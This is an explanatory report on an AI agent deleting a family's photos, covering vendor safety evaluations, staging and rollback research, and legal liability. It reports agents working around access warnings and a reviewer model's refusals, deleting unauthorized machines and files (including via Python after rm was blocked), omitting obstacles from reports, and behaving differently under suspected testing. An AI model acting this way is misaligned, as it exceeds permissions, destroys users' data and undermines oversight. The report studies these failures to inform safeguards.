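| Destructive action in office tasks, without rules on when to ask | 2.9% | 0.0% |
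| Destructive action in office tasks, with those rules | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended outcome in office tasks, with those rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Working around a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Serious misbehavior in replayed programming tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

In the office tasks, the agent works in realistic applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. The ambiguity and similar-looking items make the tasks a fair comparison with a cluttered desktop. However, deleting the wrong entry from a sales program is quite different from running `rm -rf` on a folder, and someone can often restore the entry.

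The rules on when to ask list the actions that need the user's approval. OpenAI includes them by default, so the second row of the table is closer to what users get. With the rules, none of the tested models took a destructive action, including the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6. That is encouraging, but such rules only work if the model recognizes that an action is destructive, and Claude may not have recognized this with the photo folder.

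An agent with zero failures in *n* tasks could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, because an agent with that rate would complete all *n* tasks without a failure about 5% of the time. After 300 tasks without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. To rule out a rate of one wrongful deletion in 100,000 tasks with 95% confidence, OpenAI would need about 300,000 tasks without a failure.

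The tests with warnings and refusals begin just after something has blocked the agent. In one, the agent has met an obstacle such as an "access denied" error. In the other, a second model that reviews the agent's commands has refused to let it run one. A well-behaved agent stops or finds a safer way to finish the job. In the first test, Sol looked for a way around the warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, though OpenAI notes that most of these situations had low stakes. In the second, Sol mostly retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup.

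None of this involves sorting files, but it matters for tidying because many safeguards work by producing an error. An agent that treats errors as obstacles may well respond to a failed `rmdir` by running `rm -rf`, in which case choosing the safer command first only delays the loss.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how Astra behaves when its instructions leave something out. It ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Davidov's request similarly didn't mention deleting files, although organizing a family's computer is very different from a hacking exercise.

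### Tests based on real programming work

For the last row of the table, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given Codex. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had both models produce a new one. A language model simulated the results of their commands, so no real files were at risk. An automated monitor then checked for behavior that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking.

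The monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, or about once in 740 tasks and once in 1,600. The difference is too large to be a fluke. If the flags are independent, a 95% range for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. The monitor also flagged behavior such as disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data, so these are not rates of wrongful deletion. None of the four examples OpenAI describes for Astra is a deletion. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' work differs from outside customers' work.

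The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI had another model pick the genuine session from a pair, it picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and models may behave better than usual in what looks like a test. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the suspicions that appeared in its reasoning don't explain the improvement.

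An older test is closer to Davidov's situation. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gave models a task in a workspace where it had planted a user's changes and data in the way. The models had to finish the task without overwriting them. Tidying a desktop without deleting a folder of photos poses the same basic problem, but the test involves programming, and its task is far more likely to conflict with the user's data than one in ordinary use.

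GPT-5.5 left the user's data alone in 88% of runs and Sol in 83%. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did so in 81% and 73%. An agent could get a perfect score by doing nothing, so OpenAI also counted how often a model both finished the task correctly and left the data alone. GPT-5.5 and Sol each did both in 44% of runs, Terra in 37% and Luna in 32%.

The same system card describes a case at OpenAI that looks a lot like the one in Davidov's thread. An employee had authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the card. When Sol couldn't find them where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It stopped their running programs and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the employee objected. Sol clearly treated permission for one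 deletion as permission for another, which is only one possible explanation of Davidov's case.

### Do newer models do better?

OpenAI's models got slightly worse before they got better. Besides scoring lower for sparing planted data, Sol took more serious unwanted actions than GPT-5.5 in replayed programming work. OpenAI suspected this was partly because Sol was more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, and advised users to supervise its work, particularly in long sessions. The lower planted-data score may have another explanation, since OpenAI had tested earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them.

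Sol was also no better than GPT-5.2, a model several versions older, at asking for confirmation while operating a computer. On OpenAI's general test of this behavior, Sol scored 0.93 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.94.

Astra then improved on Sol in every row of the table where Sol had room to improve, but not on every measure outside it. For example, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for login credentials, the behavior that led to the PocketOS agent deleting a live database.

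The newest results, covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), are for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI's launch post in November reported fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than with GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. That is worrying for anyone in Davidov's position, who needs to hear about a loss promptly.

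It is harder to tell whether Claude has improved. The losses with Opus 5 and Fable 5 show that recent Claude models still make these mistakes, but not how often. Anthropic's automated check misses 17% of overreaches, but that figure doesn't measure how often Claude attempts them.

Better models may not reduce losses, either. People give a capable agent more and longer jobs and watch it less closely. If a new model is half as likely to delete the wrong folder on each job but does four times as many jobs, the number of lost folders doubles.

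## What would have prevented the loss or made it reversible?

Moving the photo folder off the desktop before starting Cowork would have saved the photos, as would a backup on a disk that Cowork couldn't reach. Both are easy, but they depend on the user expecting trouble from ordinary tidying. Anthropic could have protected users who didn't expect trouble by having the app keep the files the agent deleted until the user had checked the result.

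The table applies each remedy to the case as Claude described it, where a script ran `rm -rf` on a folder Claude thought was empty.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Would it have saved the photos? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the photos out of the connected folder | User | Yes | Remembering every folder that matters |
| Let the agent work on a copy | User | Yes, if the user checked the copy before discarding the original | Time to check |
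| Keep a backup the agent can't reach | User | Yes, for photos stored on the Mac | A second disk |
| Forbid deletion in the request | User | Perhaps | Almost nothing |
| Take away the delete command | Anthropic | Perhaps | Leftovers pile up, and the agent has other ways to delete |
| Make the photo folder read-only | Anthropic and user | Yes | The agent can't sort that folder |
| List the files before approval | Anthropic | Probably, with a file count | The app has to know what a script will do |
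| Move deleted files to the Trash | Anthropic | Yes, if this caught every deletion | Disk space |
| Take a snapshot before each task | Anthropic or user | Yes, for photos stored on the Mac | Disk space |

### Precautions for the user

Anthropic recommended a dedicated working folder, but that doesn't suit a request to organize a desktop, because the files to be organized are already on the desktop. Davidov could instead have moved the photos elsewhere first. Another iCloud Drive folder would have been the best place, since moving them out of iCloud would also have removed the copy on Apple's servers. However, it is hard to remember every folder that needs moving.

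If Cowork works on copies of files, its mistakes don't affect the originals. One early user described creating a folder for Cowork on launch day and copying a couple of hundred files into it for two writing jobs.

A Mac can copy 15 years of photos quickly by cloning their folder on the same disk. The clone shares the original's storage until someone changes a file, so it takes up almost no extra space at first. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) reports cloning 1,000 files this way in 6.3 milliseconds. The time depends on the number of files rather than their size, so at the same rate 27,000 photos would take less than a fifth of a second. A clone survives the deletion of the original, but it doesn't protect against a broken disk.

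A copy of an iCloud folder can lack the files' contents if iCloud has moved them off the Mac. In one reported case, Cowork copied the empty placeholders iCloud had left, then ran `rm -rf` on the originals and destroyed 110 legal documents. Anyone copying an iCloud folder should download it first and open a few files in the copy.

A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. In the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, the agents deleted both the data and the backups their users relied on.

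### Why an instruction is weaker than a technical limit

Davidov could have added "leave empty folders where they are" to the request, which would have removed the reason to run `rm`. "Don't delete anything" is also easy to add and probably works most of the time, but it would have been a weaker instruction because a model that mistakes a folder for an empty one may not treat removing it as deletion.

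Models don't always follow even precise instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow the user's instructions. Sometimes it ignored them. In other cases, the software had condensed a long session to make room, which removed the instruction from the text the model was working from.

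Two of the reports closely resemble Davidov's case. One user asked Claude Code to remove a folder only if it was empty, and it ran `rm -rf` on a folder full of files the user had no other copy of. Another user reported that Codex had deleted personal photos over two days, although written rules limited its deletions to the project folder.

These reports show the weakness of relying on an instruction alone, though they can't be used to estimate how often instructions fail. An instruction protects files only if it stays in the model's context and the model applies it at every relevant step. If a folder is read-only, the operating system blocks the deletion whether or not the model has identified the folder correctly.

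### Limits the app could set

Taking away the `rm` command doesn't reliably prevent deletion, because an agent that can write programs has many other ways to delete a file. Zhong and colleagues list several, including `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`. In one report, Codex's software blocked `rm` and the agent deleted the files through Python instead.

Blocking deletion also gets in the way of legitimate work, so people turn the protection off. A Cursor user did this to let the agent clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

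Restricting what the agent can change in a folder works better than restricting which commands it can run. The app could have made only the photo folder read-only and left the rest of the desktop open to changes. It could suggest this whenever a connected folder contains thousands of pictures. The user would still have to accept the suggestion, and the agent then couldn't sort those pictures.

Moving files to the Trash would have been closest to what a Mac user expects, and Davidov did look there. In February, every change Cowork made to a connected folder passed from the virtual machine to the Mac. The app could in principle have caught deletions at that point, whichever command caused them, and moved the files to the Trash. Scripts create and remove many temporary files, so the app would need a way to keep them from filling up the Trash. The Trash also wouldn't help with overwritten files,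 such as the pictures that the Cursor user's renaming script destroyed.

A count of the files to be deleted in the permission request would probably have alerted Davidov, but it is hard to produce. When an agent asks to run a script, the app generally can't tell from the script's text which files it will delete. To find out reliably, the app would have to run the script where it can do no harm and check which files were deleted.

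### The launch-day argument about rollback

A snapshot before each task would have made both deletion and overwriting reversible. On launch day, the Hacker News commenter jryio complained that Cowork had no snapshots, revision history or rollback.

Many replies pointed out that such tools already existed. Some linked to explanations of the Mac's snapshots and saved document versions, and one commenter noted that online work services can usually recover old documents. jryio added a response to the original comment: "that's wonderful, but Claude Cowork does not use it."

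The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought in *Claude Coworks* that the worry about deleted files had "a rather simple solution", which was to back up the folder somewhere Claude can't reach and restore it if files are deleted.

Mowshowitz was right that this works, and the commenters were right about the tools. The Davidovs got their photos back through a service Apple had already built. But jryio had the better argument about the product, because snapshots and backups help only people who set them up beforehand. The app could identify the folders the agent was about to change, so it could have taken the snapshot itself.

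In Zhong and colleagues' study, the harm was permanent in 40% of cases with a known outcome, and recovery took substantial effort in another 29%. The true shares may be lower, because people are more likely to report bad outcomes.

### How staging works

Researchers have gone further than snapshots with staging, which keeps the agent's changes out of the real files until the user accepts them. The most thoroughly tested example is YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built for Linux. It sits between the agent and the disk and keeps a map of what the agent should see.

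If an agent runs `rm -rf photos` under YoloFS, the system marks the photos as absent in its map but leaves them on the disk. The agent's next listing doesn't show the folder, just as if it had been deleted. If the agent edits a file, YoloFS makes a separate copy and applies the edit there. A rename changes only the map, so even a huge folder moves without being copied.

After each command, YoloFS records a snapshot and gives the agent a summary of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. An agent that believed it had removed an empty folder would see from the summary that it had deleted thousands of pictures. It could then go back to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned attempt, so the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake.

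The agent can't commit its own work, so at the end the user reviews the overall changes and either commits them to the real files or aborts, which discards them.

The researchers tested this with 11 small programming projects in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, though nobody had told it to look for anything unusual.

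In the remaining three, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project's source files to another folder and then deleted the originals. Claude noted the deletion but considered it normal. An agent that thinks it has moved a family's photos could likewise consider the loss of the old folder normal, unless the summary clearly shows that the photos never reached another location.

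The researchers count all 11 as protected because the changes were still waiting for the user's approval. That is a fair description of the software, but they didn't test whether real people would catch the three bad changes. Users can be as inattentive during a final review as they are with permission prompts. A final review does have the advantages of happening only once and showing what happened to the files instead of a command.

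YoloFS didn't make ordinary work noticeably harder. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without, and needed the user's attention about half as often. Reading and writing a large file was at most 2% slower than on a normal Linux disk. In a longer test, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds. Overhead varies a lot between designs. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reported a 14.5% slowdown, or about 1.8 seconds per operation, which would still be worth accepting to keep the photos.

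Cowork also ran its commands in Linux in February, so Anthropic could conceivably have put a similar layer between the virtual machine and the Mac's folders, though nobody has reported trying this.

### Other designs for staging and rollback

Zhao's system runs on Macs as well as Linux. It clones the folder, lets the agent work freely in the clone, and asks for approval when the agent wants to copy its changes back. When applied to records of real programming sessions, the system cut the share of actions that needed approval from 53% to about 1%. It also compares the clone with the current originals before merging, in case the owner has edited a file in the meantime.

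*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) covers documents, spreadsheets and slides, so it is the closest to what people use Cowork for. The system records the agent's changes so that someone can review them, then accept them or roll them back. It shows changed cells in a spreadsheet and changed slides in a presentation. For file types it can't compare in detail, it shows previews from before and after. Previews would help with one edited picture but not with 27,000 missing ones, where a count is more useful.

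Undo can also help agents complete more tasks, which gives companies a commercial reason to build it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) let an agent that got stuck return to an earlier point with notes on what had gone wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%.

The system restores both the files and the agent's own record of the session, and both are necessary. When the researchers rewound only the record, the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding at all. The agent was then working from an outdated description of the files. A product that restored a user's desktop without informing the agent might cause a similar problem, since the agent's record would still describe the files as they were before the restoration.

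### What undo can't fix

An undo feature can only restore what it saved. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tests, an agent without a rewind feature overwrote six deliberately damaged sample files and later tried to recreate them. Like the originals, the new files failed to open, but their contents were different. An agent has even less chance of recreating a lost family photo.

Under staging, the real folder doesn't change until the user commits the changes, so iCloud would have had no deletion to sync to other devices. With a snapshot, iCloud could still have removed the photos from every device before anyone noticed. Davidov could then have copied the folder back from the snapshot, but iCloud would probably have had to upload it all again.

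Disk space matters more for photos than for code. A snapshot of the Davidovs' folder would have kept an estimated 135 gigabytes of pictures on the disk after the deletion. Someone who asks an agent to clear space on a full laptop won't get that space back until the snapshot is deleted. Staging takes little extra space for sorting and renaming, but an agent that edited every picture would need room for a second copy of the whole library.

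Restoring earlier files also gets more complicated with time. *NaSh* (2025), which describes another system that holds changes until the user commits them, warns that restoring an old version of a file can cause inconsistencies if other work has relied on the newer one. A Hacker News commenter raised much the same objection to rollback on Cowork's launch day. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if only the files are restored, the state of running programs no longer matches them. These problems would hardly have mattered for a folder of old photos that nothing else depended on.

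Restoring a file snapshot can't undo an email or a payment. A snapshot of the programmer's computer also wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose database was on Railway's servers. An agent can sometimes reverse an outside action with a second one, such as shutting down a server it has just rented, but developers have to plan for each case. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to undo outside effects.

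### Which products offer recovery now

Several programming agents have an undo feature, but a user could easily overestimate what it covers. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each request, and the command `/rewind` returns files to that point. According to Anthropic, `/rewind` reverses only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools, not those made by shell commands, so it would not have reversed `rm -rf`.

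Cursor has a "Restore Checkpoint" button. In *"Undo all" does not bring back deleted files* (2025), a user reported that a different button failed to restore a file the agent had deleted. A reply in the forum thread *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file* acknowledged a known issue in which Cursor's undo could remove a whole file instead of reversing the latest edits. In *Bug Report*, on Google's developer forum, a user described a "Restore" button that deleted files the agent had worked on later in the conversation. It is safer to try such a button on unimportant files before relying on it.

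OpenDev, a terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), is more thorough. It logs the agent's file operations and takes a snapshot at every step that changes files, using Git, the version-control program most programmers use. This suits source code but works much less well for a photo library, because Git stores its own copy of every file it tracks.

OpenAI's Sandbox Agents offer snapshots, according to *TClone* (2026), but they work in separate environments. *TClone* found that existing agent environments generally couldn't roll back a person's own live workspace, such as a desktop.

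Cowork doesn't appear to offer snapshots, staging or undo. Anthropic's current list of Cowork's safety measures includes the prompt before permanent deletion, but none of these features.

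## Who is responsible when an agent deletes someone's files?

Anthropic's terms make users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. In the United States, those terms may well determine who pays for a loss, but a contract can't settle who deserves the blame, and it generally doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. In the European Union, a law taking effect on 9 December 2026 will stop companies from using such terms to avoid paying when defective software destroys private data.

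### Blame: Davidov and Anthropic

Davidov chose to run a product less than four weeks old on a desktop that held irreplaceable pictures. He connected the folder and approved a deletion, and he had no Time Machine backup, although Anthropic advised users to back up important files. According to dev.ua, his fund had replaced its analysts with AI agents, so he was not new to the technology. He could also have checked what was on the desktop, which Anthropic had no way to do.

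The user's best defence is that the approval he reported covered only temporary Office files. Someone who tells a cleaner to throw out old newspapers hasn't agreed to lose the photo albums. The missing backup made the mistake much more serious, but it didn't cause the deletion.

The case against Anthropic starts with its advertising, in which it invited people who couldn't program to hand over a cluttered desktop "and walk away". The company also had reason to expect this kind of failure. At least three users had publicly reported similar deletions by Claude Code in the last three months of 2025, and Cowork's virtual machine didn't protect connected folders. Anthropic could also have built a safeguard into the app instead of leaving precautions to each user.

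Anthropic can reply that Cowork was a research preview and that it warned users on launch day that the agent could delete files, although the warning didn't clearly cover a request that never mentioned deleting anything. All agents make mistakes, and it is hard to show that releasing this one was careless without knowing how often it wrongly deletes files.

On the reported facts, Anthropic deserves most of the blame for the deletion, though Davidov is mostly to blame for trying a new tool on files with no backup. This judgment depends heavily on the wording of a permission prompt that nobody has published. If the prompt named the photo folder, Davidov would deserve much more of the blame for the deletion.

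Claude wrote "I made a mistake", but a language model can't pay compensation. Treating its apology as the end of the matter would leave the family to bear the loss.

### The wife's position

Davidov's wife had taken the photos, and they were on her computer. None of the reports mentions whether she knew or agreed that he would use an AI agent. She may have agreed, and Davidov may not have thought it worth posting. But if she only wanted help with a messy desktop, she did not consent to an experimental program rearranging 15 years of pictures.

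This makes Davidov's choice harder to defend. People can reasonably take risks with their own files that they shouldn't take with someone else's, at least without asking. It also weakens the argument about backups. As the Mac's owner, she was normally responsible for setting up Time Machine, but while not doing so meant accepting the risk of a broken disk, it didn't mean accepting the risk of someone else running an agent on her computer.

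Her forgiveness, which Landymore mentions, settles the matter between the two of them. It has no bearing on what Anthropic should have done.

Legal ownership may be more complicated. In California, most property that either spouse acquires during a marriage belongs to both. That could include the Mac, though nobody has published when or how the couple acquired it. Joint ownership would make it harder to argue that Davidov had no right to use the computer, but the photos would still be hers in the ordinary sense.

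### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic tells users on its Cowork safety page, "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf." Its examples include "data accessed or modified". The page had the same sentence in February 2026, and Anthropic has since added scheduled tasks and computer use to the examples.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025 and was in force at the time of the incident. It covers Cowork on Anthropic's plans for individuals (Free, Pro and Max). Team and Enterprise customers have separate commercial terms. Nobody has reported which plan Davidov had, and if he used a Team account belonging to his fund, the consumer terms wouldn't apply.

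The terms define "Actions" as steps the service takes on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software or processing data, and make the user responsible for all of them. Users also acknowledge that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they should independently confirm an Action's accuracy before relying on it. That advice is reasonable for a summary or a spreadsheet but makes little sense for `rm -rf`, which deletes the files before there is a result to confirm.

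Anthropic provides the service "as is", without warranties, and excludes liability for all damages as far as the law allows, including those caused by its own negligence and those it could foresee. In case a court rejects that exclusion, the company also caps its total liability at $100 or what the user paid over the previous six months, whichever is more. Someone who had paid $20 a month for Pro for those six months could recover at most $120, and someone on the $200 Max plan at most $1,200. Anthropic does not refund subscription fees except where its terms or the law provide otherwise.

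Loyal Agents, a website that compares AI companies' terms, lists a cap similar to Anthropic's for consumers who use xAI's Grok. It is set at the fees paid or $100, whichever is greater.

Two other clauses matter when the files belong to someone else. The user guarantees that they have all the permissions Claude needs to take Actions. If Davidov needed his wife's permission and didn't have it, he may have broken this promise. The user also agrees to indemnify Anthropic (cover its costs) for claims arising from the use of Actions. His wife probably isn't bound by a contract she never accepted, so the cap shouldn't limit her own claim. But if she sued Anthropic, the company could try to make her husband pay, and if it succeeded, a couple who share their money would gain nothing. Whether a court would enforce the indemnity against a consumer is uncertain.

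European customers get better terms. In the version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, Anthropic accepts that customers have legal rights if the service is faulty and that it can't limit its liability where the law forbids it. It caps its liability at €100 or six months' fees and lets customers sue in their local courts. In its British terms, Anthropic goes further and accepts responsibility for foreseeable loss caused by its own negligence, up to £100 or six months' fees. Because Anthropic warns users that files may be deleted, it would struggle to argue that such a loss was unforeseeable. Neither version includes the indemnity clause.

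### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the EU market from that day on. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added 9 December itself in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

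The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, give AI systems as an example of software and treat their providers as manufacturers.

The Davidovs live in the United States, so the directive doesn't apply to them. But suppose a family in Lyon lost its photos in the same way to a version of Cowork that the directive covers.

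The directive covers "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes", and the recitals give the example of files deleted from a hard drive. Family photos clearly qualify. However, data used even partly for work are excluded. If the woman in Lyon sold any of her photographs, she could claim nothing under the directive for those. Physical property, by contrast, is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work.

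This exclusion would rule out claims for several of the best-known losses. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, PocketOS's founder blamed both Cursor's agent and Railway's API, the interface through which the agent deleted the data. But the database belonged to a business, and only natural persons can claim under the directive.

Under the recitals, deleted data doesn't automatically count as a material loss if the victim can retrieve it at no cost, for example from a backup or by downloading it again. Davidov got the files back through iCloud, with no reported fee. A family in the same position could still claim for any photos it couldn't recover and for money it spent on recovery, such as on disk-recovery software, but probably not for much else.

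Even a family that lost all its photos might receive little for material loss, because old family pictures have almost no market value and nobody can recreate them. The loss is mainly sentimental, and the directive covers non-material losses only as far as national law allows, so compensation for the same deleted album could vary by country. A few hours of panic wouldn't count as psychological injury, which requires medically recognized harm.

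A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. The family would point out that Anthropic recommended Cowork for organizing a desktop and aimed it at people who can't read shell commands. Anthropic would point to its warnings. Under the directive, the family couldn't prove a defect merely by showing that Anthropic later added a safer version.

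The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard without a log of the session. Under the directive, once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order Anthropic to disclose relevant evidence, and has to presume a defect if the company refuses. The court also has to presume a defect if the family shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Deleting a full folder while tidying a desktop looks like an obvious malfunction, although Anthropic could try to rebut the presumption. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model works.

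Anyone who suffers the damage can claim compensation, so the wife wouldn't need a subscription or a contract with Anthropic. It might help her that her husband was the one using Cowork, because a court can't reduce a manufacturer's liability on the grounds that a third party contributed to the damage, but it may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. If the husband claimed, Anthropic could argue that he carelessly approved a deletion. That normally wouldn't reduce the wife's compensation, since he would be a third party to her claim, unless national law made her responsible for what he did. Her own failure to keep a backup could still count against her.

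Anthropic couldn't rely on the €100 cap against either of them, because the directive forbids contracts that limit this liability. It would also struggle to use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, since users had been reporting similar deletions since 2025.

The directive makes the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component jointly liable. If the application and the model came from different companies, as with Cursor and Claude in the PocketOS case, the family might be able to claim the full amount from either one. Anthropic makes both Cowork and Claude, so in this example there is no second company to hold liable.

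A European family that lost its photos in February 2026 couldn't use these rules. The old directive, from 1985, still applies to products that were on the market before the changeover, and it has no equivalent of the provision on destroyed data. The old directive could apply to Cowork even after the changeover, because a software update makes a product legally new only if it is a "substantial modification". This generally means that the update changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Anthropic changes Cowork every few weeks, and it isn't clear how a court would decide when such a service reached the market.

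### What a US consumer could claim

The United States has no equivalent law for destroyed data. Under Anthropic's terms, California law applies and disputes go to courts in San Francisco. A claim for a loss of this size could go to small-claims court. A US customer would have four main options.

The most obvious claim is for breach of contract or warranty, but it is probably the weakest, because Anthropic has disclaimed nearly everything a customer could sue over.

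A claim for misleading advertising looks more promising. Deleting a folder of photos without asking would break Anthropic's launch-day promise that Claude would ask before significant actions. Under California's consumer laws, the customer would generally have to show that they relied on the promise and lost something as a result. The subscription fee might count as that loss, but the customer would then probably get a refund of the fee rather than compensation for 15 years of photos.

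The customer could also sue for negligence, arguing that Anthropic designed the product carelessly. The terms exclude this too, but California doesn't let companies use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and its courts have refused to enforce some releases from gross negligence. An ordinary design mistake would be unlikely to count as gross negligence.

The last option is strict product liability, which resembles the European system. It is uncertain whether US courts would treat an AI agent as a product, or deleted files as damaged property. In *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg says judges and regulators are still working out whether liability standards apply to AI at all. The firm cites a Senate bill that would bring AI tools under product liability rules.

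All four again raise the problem of value, because US courts usually award the market value of lost property or the cost of replacing it, not what it meant to the owner.

Mathews, an American lawyer who advises small businesses, argues in *Your AI Just Deleted Everything. Now What?* that a company's disclaimers may be weaker than they look if the company knew about the defect. Mathews was writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released despite its own unfavorable test results. A customer could make a similar argument about Anthropic and the Claude Code deletions of 2025. But a published warning helps both sides, because it shows that the company knew of the risk and that it told its customers.

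Mathews also advises users to record what access they gave an agent, because they have a better case if it exceeded limited permissions than if it had full access. Davidov would do fairly well by this standard, since he connected a folder rather than the whole computer and says he approved only one kind of deletion. Having the text of the prompt would help even more.

### Claims and court rulings so far

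No public report mentions a legal claim, refund or regulatory action over the deletion of the Davidovs' photos, though a refund could have happened privately. The family had little left to sue for once the files were restored.

There also appears to be no published ruling in any country on who has to pay when an AI agent deletes a user's files. Anthropic's help page is categorical about the user's responsibility, but the company has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. The lawsuit in that headline concerns attacks by OpenAI's agents, not lost files.

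The closest ruling is *Capconvert v. Brown*, which a federal magistrate judge in Northern California issued on 28 July 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker summarizes the case in *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). Capconvert, a marketing agency, had accused its former employee Benjamin Brown of taking trade secrets, and a court had temporarily barred him from using the agency's information or any AI agents built with it. Brown said he told his agent to stop, but a background process kept using the data. The judge refused to separate Brown's conduct from the agent's, and wrote that the distinction "rings hollow". Brown also said he was only a layperson, but this did not help him.

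A court that followed this reasoning might not accept a husband's claim that the agent deleted his wife's photos and he didn't. But the order against Brown specifically banned the use of those agents, and no such order applied to the Davidovs' desktop. The ruling also covered only what Brown owed Capconvert, not whether a user whose agent ignores instructions can recover anything from the agent's maker.
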